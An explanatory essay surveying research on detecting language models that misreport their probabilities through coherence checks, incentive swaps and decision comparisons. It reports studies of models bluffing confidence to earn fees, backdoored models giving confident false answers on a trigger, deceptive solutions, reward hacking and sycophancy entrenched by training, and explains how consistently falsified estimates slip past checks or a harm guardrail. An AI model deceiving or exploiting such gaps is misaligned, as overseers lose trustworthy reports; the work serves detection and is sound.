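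Stronger evidence of strategic misreporting would be a violation that changes when the tester changes what is at stake for the model. The question and its difficulty stay the same, so they can't explain the change, but the text describing the stakes can. It may contain a number that acts as an anchor, or reveal what the user hopes to hear. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, describing the payoffs of a decision was enough to shift the small models' probabilities.

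A tester can rule out some of these causes by keeping the wording and the numbers but swapping which answer benefits the model. An anchor should shift the estimate in the same direction in both versions, whereas the shift from misreporting should reverse. Testing for flattery requires a separate control that changes what the user hopes to hear but not the model's payoff. Even then, the tester may not be able to tell whether the flattery is strategic. Shi and colleagues point out that a model could agree with users because it represents that agreement earns good ratings, and from outside this looks the same as a trained habit.

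A model's stated probabilities may disagree with its choices. If a model states a 0.10 chance of a recession but buys insurance at $20 per $100 of cover, it acts as though the chance were above 0.20. It might be hiding a higher estimate, but it might also be cautious by habit, choose partly at random, or write numbers that are mostly unrelated to how it decides.

### Do stated probabilities explain a model's choices?

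Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, tested for this last pattern without assuming anything about what the models value. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for many patients. If that number reflects everything the model uses about whether a patient is ill, it should diagnose the disease equally often in those who are ill and those who aren't. If it diagnoses the ill ones more often, its choices depend on information missing from the stated probability. The test allows for a model that dislikes risk or sometimes chooses at random.

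The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, which they repeated five times. They asked the model for a probability in one session and, in another, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but to very different degrees. Adding the true diagnosis to the stated probability improved predictions of the model's choice by less than 1% in some combinations and by 23% for DeepSeek on fever. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the stated probabilities are often close to sufficient for explaining the choices, but that each model and task needs its own check.

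Random variation between repetitions is an innocent explanation for some of this, because it can remove information from a stated probability without any intent to hide it. The stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10 across repetitions. If a model's estimates are 40% for one patient and 20% for another, but noise makes it state 30% for both, its later choices will still favour a diagnosis for the first patient.

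The researchers also gave their prediction program the patient's details, to test whether they explained the missing information. The true diagnosis still improved the predictions significantly in 12 of the 16 combinations, although for DeepSeek on diabetes the gain was only 0.01%. These gains are weak evidence of hidden beliefs. The models never saw the diagnosis, so once the program has everything the models saw, the diagnosis should add nothing, whatever the models believe. The gains probably mean that the program did not fully use the patient's details.

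Yamin and colleagues' other tests found fewer problems. A model should choose "yes" over "no" more often as its stated probability rises. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the tests found no significant reversals of this pattern, though reversals were more common when deferring was one of the two options. The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared or absolute error. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers about as much as repetition did, but it changed Llama's by about 0.22, more than twice as much as repetition did.

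Llama's reaction does not look strategic. Squared error rewards an honest probability, but absolute error rewards rounding it to 0 or 1, so a model trying to get a good score would respond differently to the two rules. Llama's answers moved by the same amount under both. A tester who only looked for changes after mentioning a reward could have mistaken that shift for misreporting.

The study also included a total-probability check, and the models that did best on the tests of choices did not consistently do best on this check. Setting a limit on incoherence therefore cannot replace comparing a model's probabilities with its decisions. Passing that comparison does not establish honesty either. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent that states random probabilities and acts at random would pass their main test.

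### A game in which overconfidence pays

A tester can be sure that a model is misreporting only if they know the model's own estimate. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, met this condition by giving a language model its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high or low confidence, and a simulated user decided whether to pay it to do the task. The model earned its fee even if it failed, but a failure could reduce the user's trust in later rounds.

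They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If the user expected honesty, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so the model could claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

The researchers ran the game in 100 settings, varying the user's beliefs about the model and the importance of present and future fees. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. Its decisions were still consistent with its stated expectations. When it stated what it expected to earn from each report, it chose the one with the higher expected earnings 95% of the time. It would have bluffed more if it had judged the user correctly. The user would always accept a confident report, but the model put the chance of this at 68% on average.

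In a second experiment, the model estimated its own chance of answering mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726. This gap of 0.096 doubled to 0.192 inside the game. Its confidence also became less informative. On average, it had been 0.285 more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, and this difference fell to 0.139.

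Based on these numbers, if the model stated its chance of being right inside the game and its chance of being wrong outside it, and was otherwise coherent, the two would sum to about 1.10 on average. That is right at the most common cut-off for a single pair, so many of the false reports would pass, but the average over a few hundred pairs would easily reveal the shift. If the tester asked both questions inside the game, however, the model could keep the sum at 1 by inflating one answer and deflating the other. Arghal and colleagues detected the distortion without using the rules of probability, by comparing reports made with and without the incentive.

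The game's design gave the model a motive to misreport, so the experiment shows what a model does when it benefits from misreporting, but not how often models misreport in ordinary use.

### Asking again in a fresh session

The argument for coherence checks assumes that a model will not keep up a false answer in a new session. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Confidently Deceptive*. They asked models how likely each answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The main models were the open-weight Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. In some prompts, the researchers asked for a false answer. In others, they only put the model under pressure to mislead, and a separate model read its reasoning and answer to judge whether it had misled.

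When Qwen was told to make its false answers to a set of ethical dilemmas believable, it rated them 0.44 for how well it could defend them but only 0.07 for truth. Telling it to sound as certain as possible raised the defensibility rating to 0.85, while the truth rating fell to 0.05. A tester who asks only "how confident are you?" might therefore get a number that reflects how well the model can defend its answer.

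The researchers then showed the same model its answer in a fresh session, without the instruction that had produced it. For deceptive answers that nobody had asked for, the average probability Qwen and GLM gave that the answer was true ranged from 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and the test. For the other answers, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.81.

Asad and colleagues also measured how well a low stated probability of truth identifies deceptive answers. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer has a lower stated probability than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For deception that nobody had requested, the scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. The highest score, 0.99, came from data that included instructed falsehoods, and differences between the prompts may explain part of it. An honest answer can also have a low stated probability,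 since a model may give its best guess on a hard question and correctly rate it as unlikely to be true.

The method failed on some models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours installed by training. These models answered yes/no questions correctly until the user's message contained a harmless trigger, such as a woman's name, and then gave the opposite answer. When triggered, versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B gave their false answers average probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87. The Qwen version's confidence distinguished false answers from true ones no better than guessing. This resembles the whole false distribution in the election example, because the model's probabilities support the false answer. We can't tell from the reports whether such a model is concealing the right answer or has, in effect, replaced it. Asad and colleagues stress that even their successful results concern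 reported beliefs rather than verified internal ones.

### Deceptive solutions to mathematics problems

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, 2026) used a different kind of coherence to detect deception. They had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related mathematics problems, either honestly or under instructions to write "incorrect but convincing" solutions. A far smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, then judged the solutions.

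The judge first scored each solution by the probability it assigned to the text. This method failed, because the deceptive solutions got higher scores. The researchers then measured how much the solutions in a group helped the judge to predict one another:

score = log-probability of all the solutions together − sum of their separate log-probabilities

If the judge gives a solution a probability of 0.001 by itself and 0.1 after reading another solution, that pair scores ln 100, or about 4.6. Honest solutions scored higher than deceptive ones, even though the problems were too hard for the judge.

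Coherence here means that the texts predict one another, so the result doesn't directly show whether a model's stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. Qiu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and set no cut-off for raising a warning. The deceptive solutions were also wrong by design, so the method may detect errors, including honest ones, rather than intent to deceive.

No study seems to have set a tolerance for complement, conjunction, conditional or total-probability checks and measured how much known misreporting the checks catch. *The Confidence Game* comes closest to providing what such a study needs, because it gives the model the true probability. A researcher could add questions about related events to the game and count the misses and false alarms.

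### Why Scientist AI needs honest probabilities

Scientist AI, a proposal for safer AI from the non-profit LawZero, depends heavily on a model that does not misreport its probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's central part, a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own. The Predictor counts as honest if its answers are calibrated and non-strategic, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken. The paper gives requirements and proofs for such a system, but no results from a working one.

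The Predictor's probabilities would also control a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. A small falsehood could therefore get an answer past the guardrail. Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.01 if the system withholds the answer and 0.02 if it releases it. The log-odds rise by 0.70, so a limit of 0.50 would block the answer. If the Predictor gave 0.012 instead of 0.02, the rise would be only 0.18 and the answer would go out. The two estimates differ by 0.8 percentage points, which is within a tolerance of even one percentage point.

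The Predictor is trained to be coherent. It can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, as in the total-probability check. Bengio and colleagues expect the direct answers to be "potentially incoherent", and averaging is partly meant to correct this. Training also penalises inconsistent probabilities among the explanations, so a falsely low estimate of harm would need explanations that support it and have consistent probabilities.

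The design also requires every question to have a single correct answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, explains that a hidden process could exploit any freedom to choose among equally valid probabilities. This freedom exists when a condition is impossible. If P(A) is 0, then P(A and B) is also 0, and any value of P(B given A) passes the conditional check.

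A false distribution can also be coherent, so Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that follows from the system's starting assumptions and its data. They also forbid any training signal that depends on what the Predictor's answers cause in the world, so that training never rewards a false answer for its effects.

Their safety argument concerns harms that require many coordinated false estimates or very large ones. They argue that few of the possible Predictors would make such errors, and they prove the bound

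chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof assumes that C is limited, and the paper gives arguments that both numbers are small, but no measurements.

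Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves gaps. In practice, the Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution. It may hold knowledge that it cannot express in words, and a hidden goal-seeking process inside it could give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues rely on such processes being rare and increasing training error, and do not claim that a coherence check would find them. Their argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes.

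The election example shows where the claim of rarity is most open to doubt. In that example, a single rule produced the false distribution and changed every answer in the table. If a network could learn a similar rule for understating harm, thousands of false answers would not require thousands of separate coincidences. Whether training would penalize such a rule enough to remove it depends on how tightly the data constrain the true probability of harm, which we can't determine from the coherence of the answers.

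## How should a tolerance be tested before it is relied on?

A tolerance calculated from noise, or from the losses incoherence would cause, depends on assumptions that can be wrong. The questions may not be related in the way the tester intended, and the model may be noisier on new questions than on the ones used to measure its noise. A tester can find such problems by running the full test on cases where the right result is known.

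### Errors in the questions

Suppose a program is meant to negate the question "Will parliament pass the bill by 30 June?" and writes "Will parliament reject the bill by 30 June?" Parliament may do neither by then, so a forecaster who answers 0.30 and 0.20 can be coherent, yet the complement check shows a violation of 0.50. Only a sum above 1 would be incoherent here, because the two outcomes can't both happen but a third is possible. If two questions overlap but cover every possibility, only a sum below 1 is incoherent.

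Closing dates can cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the text of combined questions, while a program set the dates, for example by taking the latest date among the original questions. If A has to happen by June and B by December, "A and B" closes in December. Unless the text keeps the June deadline for A, A happening in July counts towards "A and B" but not towards the original question about A. The combined question can then be more probable than the original one.

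A model may also interpret a conditional question causally. Suppose there is a 0.50 chance that the central bank cuts interest rates. Central banks tend to cut rates when the economy is weak, so the chance of a recession given a cut is 0.40, and the chance of both is 0.20. If the question says "if the central bank cuts rates", a model might estimate the effect of a cut instead and answer 0.24, because cuts help the economy. The product is then 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.12, which differs from 0.20 by 0.08, but this violation comes only from misinterpreting the question. The wording "Suppose you learn that the central bank has cut rates" makes the intended meaning clearer.

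Li and colleagues took similar care with negations. They asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?", which people can hear as a leading question. They also renamed the label "no" to "negative" to avoid asking "Is the label not no?" Andrews recommends giving the model the same role in every question of a batch, since there is no clear reason its answers in two different roles should agree.

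Paleka and colleagues collected more than 500 questions from forecasting sites and kept only the 242 that passed a filter for clear wording and resolution criteria. They later used a separate model call to reject sets of questions that lacked the intended logic. A model that gets a negation wrong when writing it may make the same mistake when checking it, so people should also read a random sample of the pairs. If they find no errors in 60 pairs, the error rate is probably below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 pairs with no errors. This much checking is worthwhile because even a few bad pairs can sharply raise the false-alarm rate of a strict test. If 2% of the pairs are faulty and all of them fail, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate will have a rate of about 3%.

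Once the outcomes are known, the tester can check whether they obey the assumed logic. If the records show that neither A nor B happened but "A or B" did, either the question or the record is wrong. Kotawala suspected such errors in the "A or B" questions, where making the answers coherent had slightly raised their squared error. A tester should remove any set of questions whose recorded outcomes break the logic before using the data to set a tolerance.

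### Controls that should pass

The simplest control is a simulated forecaster whose underlying probabilities are coherent, so that any warning about it is a false alarm. A program uses a known joint distribution, such as the table for the election between Alder and Birch, to calculate the correct probability for each question. It then adds noise of the size the tester measured and rounds the answer as the model does.

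Rounding can greatly change a test's false-alarm rate. Suppose each answer has the noise from the earlier example, a standard deviation of 0.058, and the forecaster rounds to the nearest five percentage points. Complement sums can then differ from 1 only by multiples of 0.05. A test that warns when the difference is more than 0.20 has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, but one that warns when it is 0.20 or more has a rate of 3.7%. Without rounding, the two rules would be equivalent.

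The tester should also simulate a forecaster whose noise pulls its answers towards 0.50, because such a forecaster may fail too often under a tolerance based on unbiased noise.

Simulated forecasters do not have the quirks of language models, so some controls should be real models with known probabilities. For example, *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained language models to imitate flips of 100 simulated coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. A tester could ask such a model about each coin, and about two coins both landing heads, and would know every right answer. If the model failed the test, that would not necessarily be a false alarm, because its answers may really be incoherent. Earlier work found that models trained on such coins struggle to state the exact bias.

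A test for misreporting also needs to be tried on ordinary models that have no incentive to give false answers. These models are persistently incoherent in ways that simulated noise does not reproduce, and the test must not flag that incoherence as misreporting.

### Controls that should fail

The tester can next add violations of known sizes to the simulated forecasters and count how many the test detects. The table does this for complement checks with the same noise, averaging each answer over three wordings and leaving out rounding:

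| Tolerance | False alarms | Detections, violation of 0.10 | Detections, violation of 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 29% | 85% | over 99% |
| 0.08 | 9% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 4% | 50% | 98% |
| 0.15 | 0.2% | 15% | 85% |

A receiver operating characteristic curve plots detections against false alarms, with a separate curve for each size of violation. For a violation of 0.20, the curve passes close to the corner where the test detects every violation and raises no false alarms. For a violation of 0.10, it stays well away from that corner, so changing the tolerance will not fix the test, and the tester needs more wordings. Real models should give similar curves when the tester adds the same violations to their answers. If their curves are worse, the simulation has probably left out some of the noise.

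The controls for misreporting are models that researchers have instructed or trained to give false probabilities, such as the backdoored models that Asad and colleagues tested. Some of these controls should falsify only one answer, and others should shift every related answer to match. Leaving out the consistent ones would make the test look better than it is. With three wordings and a tolerance of 0.12, the complement check flagged the last section's single false recession forecast about four times in five. It flags a consistently false set of answers only about 1% of the time, no more often than an honest set. If half of all misreporting models are consistent, the check detects only about 40% of misreporting models overall.

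A model instructed to lie may also behave differently from one that misreports for its own ends, so detection rates from these controls are uncertain estimates of how well the test will work in practice.

### Setting the tolerance on one set and testing it on another

A tolerance looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Suppose a tester runs 100 controls that should pass and sets the tolerance at the second-largest violation, so only one exceeds it. The false-alarm rate appears to be 1%, but on new controls of the same kind it will average 2/101, or about 2%. With 1,000 controls, ten of which exceed the tolerance, the expected rate on new ones is 1.1%. The tester should therefore fix the tolerance on one set of items and report its error rates on another.

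Kotawala used a version of this method, five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests each part with a cut-off chosen on the other four. The cut-off of about 0.15 caught 90.4% of harmful bets this way, compared with 91.0% on the full data. This test may overstate how well the cut-off works on new questions, because most sets of questions appeared in the data four times, with the questions assigned to different models each time. If copies of a set land in different parts, the cut-off is tested on questions that were also used to choose it. All the questions about one item, and all copies of them, should stay in the same part.

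The test items should also be new to the model. Li and colleagues reported results separately for 19 of their 60 medical items because those 19 came from a public benchmark that Jev's developer may have used for testing or tuning.

### When most warnings are wrong

Suppose 1% of models misreport their probabilities, and a test flags 90% of those models and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, the test flags 90 of the 100 that misreport and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15%, misreport their probabilities.

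Catching more of the misreporting models would barely help. Even if the test caught all 100, only 17% of its warnings would be right. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the test caught only 40% of the misreporting models but had a false-alarm rate of 1%, 29% of its warnings would be right. If it caught 90% and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, half of its warnings would be right.

But a rate that low is hard to verify. A tester would need to run the test on about 330 honest models and get no warnings to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.9%. Running it 330 times on one honest model would not be enough, because the results would all depend on that model's tendencies.

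A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the tester runs it on the 585 flagged models. It flags 81 of the 90 misreporting models and about 25 of the 495 honest ones, so 77% of the models it flags are misreporting. But the two tests together miss 19 of the 100 misreporting models, while the first test alone misses 10.

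The improvement mostly disappears if honest models that fail once are likely to fail again. If half of them fail again, the second test flags about 248 honest models, and only 25% of the warnings are correct. Another round of coherence checks would probably have this problem, because persistent incoherence can cause failures in both rounds. A better second test uses different evidence, such as whether the model's answers change with its incentives, or whether its choices fit its stated probabilities.

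The same test would be much more reliable for a common fault. If 30% of models had enough persistent incoherence to harm users, and the test's error rates stayed the same, 89% of its warnings would be correct. A tolerance may therefore be good enough to find models that need correcting but far too unreliable to support an accusation of misreporting.

### New subjects, readouts and models

A tolerance set on one kind of question can be wrong for another. When Li and colleagues tested Jev, it missed the complement requirement by an average of 0.080 on questions about premises and hypotheses, and by 0.036 on questions about medical papers. They cite another audit in which the average was 0.016 when Jev sorted texts by topic, no more than a paraphrase could cause. An average of 0.05 would therefore be unusually high for topic sorting but unusually low for premises and hypotheses.

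Changing the readout can change what a probability means as well as how noisy it is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared written probabilities with the share of "yes" answers when a model answered the same forecasting question ten times. The shares were clearly less accurate, but GPT-5 was the best calibrated of the tested models and Llama 4 Scout the worst under both methods. Rankings can therefore stay the same when the numbers change, though nobody seems to have established this for coherence. Andrews and Sarkar say they have not shown that their ranking of models would stay the same under other ways of asking.

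Kotawala's cut-offs, which came from bets that combined answers from four smaller models, illustrate the problem of applying a tolerance to new models. When Kotawala used four stronger models on sets of exclusive outcomes, the average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072, and half the distances were below 0.042. A cut-off of 0.15 would presumably raise fewer warnings for the stronger models, but Kotawala did not report whether it would still flag most of the harmful bets.

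Even a change of settings can affect a model's consistency. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency on reformulated questions from 60.3% to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's at 86.6%. After an update or a change of settings, the tester should use the same method to measure the noise and run the controls again, because the old tolerance may no longer fit.

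### What happens when a model is trained to be coherent?

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training signal, which would reward models for answers that nobody can exploit. A developer can compute this reward without knowing any outcomes, but that also means the reward doesn't depend on whether the probabilities are accurate.

The earlier model estimates the probability of a recession at 0.26 but states 0.10, while its stated 0.74 for no recession is honest. The two answers fall 0.16 short of summing to 1. Training that penalises only this violation could raise the first answer to 0.26, but it could also raise the second to 0.90. If it moves both equally, they become 0.18 and 0.82. This removes the violation, but the recession forecast is still 0.08 too low, and the answer that used to be honest is now 0.08 too high.

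Constant answers can also satisfy some consistency rewards. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent, but they combine the consistency reward with an ordinary one based on correct answers or another outside standard, to prevent such trivial solutions. The combined objective is

ordinary reward + λ × consistency reward

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

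In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) checked whether their consistency training had produced a trivial solution, such as a model that gives the same verdict every time. They asked language models whether a conversation broke any of a set of rules, and compared the answer with the models' separate judgments of each rule. Training reduced the inconsistency of one model, Gemma-4-31B, from 70.9% to 37.5% of new cases. It changed 36.4% of the verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of the judgments on single rules, so the model had mostly brought its overall verdicts into line with its existing judgments. The trained model also still used all three possible verdicts ("yes", "no" and "unsure"), which the inconsistency rate alone could not have shown.

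Training for accuracy can also change coherence, sometimes for the worse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to forecast events and then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks on it. The average arbitrage score fell by 75% on the conjunction check and by 15% overall, but it got worse on the complement check. If a tester had set a single tolerance based on the overall improvement, the complement check would have raised more warnings than before.

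*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that training for consistency can make a fault worse. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained 108 models to misbehave in particular ways and then applied seven consistency training methods. These methods reward a model for giving similar answers to related prompts, or across several attempts, rather than for obeying the rules of probability. Reward hacking, in which a model games its instructions or tests, fell in 63% of runs. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, fell in only 25% of runs and mostly rose in the rest.

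Africa and Mani think the results differed because flattering answers followed much the same pattern every time, so training for consistency reinforced them, while reward hacking took many different forms. Training models on their own answers without selecting for consistency also reduced reward hacking, but did not increase sycophancy. Training for consistency barely increased sycophancy in models that had already been trained to follow instructions, so the problem may be less of a concern for most commercial chatbots.

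They did not test models that hide their aims, but they expect such scheming to be coherent and goal-directed. If they are right, consistency training might strengthen strategic misreporting, as it strengthened sycophancy. This is a guess, but it is a good reason to follow their advice and test for misbehaviour again after training.

Coherence training can also support accuracy when the original model already approximates the truth well, as Qiu and colleagues prove for their own definition of coherence. This guarantee does not extend to a model with a systematic error in its original beliefs. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey, similarly concludes that existing methods mostly treat the symptoms of inconsistency and not its causes.

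Developers should therefore keep some kinds of check and all the misreporting controls out of training. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model search for checks that the first is likely to fail, which would make it harder for the first model to learn a fixed set of tests. If violations decrease on the checks used in training but not on the others, the model has probably learned little beyond those checks.

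### What to do after a warning

A single warning rarely justifies a full investigation. The tester can start with the cheapest explanations and continue only if the violation remains:

| Step | What the tester does | Explanation ruled out if the violation remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Checks the logic, dates and conditions of the questions | An error in the questions, if the tester finds none |
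| Repeat | Asks the same questions again several times | Repeat noise |
| Reword | Asks in several new wordings | Most wording noise |
| Change the readout | Compares written numbers with token probabilities or repeated answers | A fault in one readout |
| Investigate | Varies what the model has to gain and compares its probabilities with its choices | Depends on the result |

Each step should use only new answers. The original answers triggered the warning partly because their errors happened to be large, so including them in the average would make the violation look more persistent than it is.

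Repeating the same questions takes no preparation, but it leaves many false alarms uncorrected. In the running example, most of the noise comes from wording. If a coherent model exceeds the tolerance of 0.21 by chance, it will fail again about 26% of the time when asked once more in the same words, but only about 1% of the time when the questions are reworded. A tester who can run only one follow-up should therefore reword the questions, which also gives a new draw of the repeat noise.

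If the violation appears in token probabilities but not in written numbers, at least part of it comes from the way the probabilities are read out. Users who see only the written numbers may not need to worry about it. If it appears in both, the model's judgments are the more likely cause, although both readouts could share a bias towards "yes".

The investigation can begin by showing the model how the questions are related. Kotawala tried this on 20 sets of exclusive outcomes, with different models answering different questions. Each model was given the full list of outcomes, the rule that their probabilities must sum to 1, and the other models' answers. The average distance from coherence fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but no set became fully coherent. Models can still break a rule they have been given, so incoherence that remains after this step is not evidence of misreporting.

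A violation that reverses when the tester swaps which answer benefits the model is much stronger evidence, once the tester has ruled out flattery and anchoring. Until the cause is clear, users can rely on other sources or choose an option that is safe under both of the model's estimates. The tester should also record the cause of every warning. Those records will eventually show how often the tolerance raises false alarms in use, which the controls can only estimate.
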